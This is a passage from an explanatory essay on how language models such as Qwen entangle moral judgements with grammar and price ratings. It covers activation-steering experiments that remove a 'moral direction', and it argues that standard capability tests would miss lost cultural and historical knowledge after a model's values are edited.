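Some models mix up moral values with other judgements. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026, *Value Entanglement*) wrote 68 sentences about good and bad deeds, with different numbers of grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate the morality and the grammar separately. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 for grammar to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to fund clean water.

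The same thing happened with prices. Qwen's ratings of how much objects were worth had a correlation of 0.78 with shop prices when the objects appeared alone, but only 0.24 when they appeared in sentences about good or bad deeds.

To find out whether moral judgement was causing this, Cho and colleagues subtracted Qwen's average activations for morally bad sentences from those for good ones. This gave a "moral direction", which they then removed from the model's activations as it worked:

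new activations = old activations − α × (amount of the moral direction present) × moral direction

The formula removes the moral direction when α = 1 and reverses it when α = 2. For example, it changes an amount of 3 to 0 when α = 1 and to −3 when α = 2. In the best case, this kind of change raised the correlation between Qwen's ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. It also improved the grammar ratings.

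Values and abilities clearly overlapped inside this model, but the overlap was hurting the ability. Weakening the moral signal improved the ability but also lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to as low as 0.68. Cho and colleagues suppressed a value without replacing it with another, so we can learn little from their result about swapping one culture's morals for another's.

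Base models already had the overlap, so pretraining is at least one source of it. But capable models don't always have it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o mini showed no such confusion in their ratings, although embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers, still did.

### What the ability tests would miss

Most of the evidence that a model kept its abilities comes from tests of arithmetic, coding and general knowledge. These tests are good at detecting broad damage, but they would hardly show it if a model forgot how Jordanians mourn or could no longer explain why many Egyptians disapprove of divorce. Only the trivia questions among Solaiman and Dennison's 18 tests might have covered such knowledge, and Hirundo's ten programming tasks could not have.

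The models in *Aligned but Flattened* lost much of their ability to answer differently for different countries, which a mathematics test would not have shown. Training a model towards one group's answers seems especially likely to cause such a loss, because it rewards the model only for giving those answers, not for retaining knowledge of how other groups would answer.

Removing political restrictions raises a similar problem. CBS News reported in October 2026 that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*). That answer alone doesn't show whether the model never learned about the event or won't discuss it. An edited model might discuss it fluently but make up the facts, so researchers have to check its answers against the historical record.

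A better test would ask a model about customs and history in many countries, and have it predict how people there answer surveys, before and after its values are changed. A copy trained on neutral material would serve as a control. A test of an edited Qwen model should also ask it to explain the Chinese government's argument about Taiwan, which it can do accurately without endorsing the argument.
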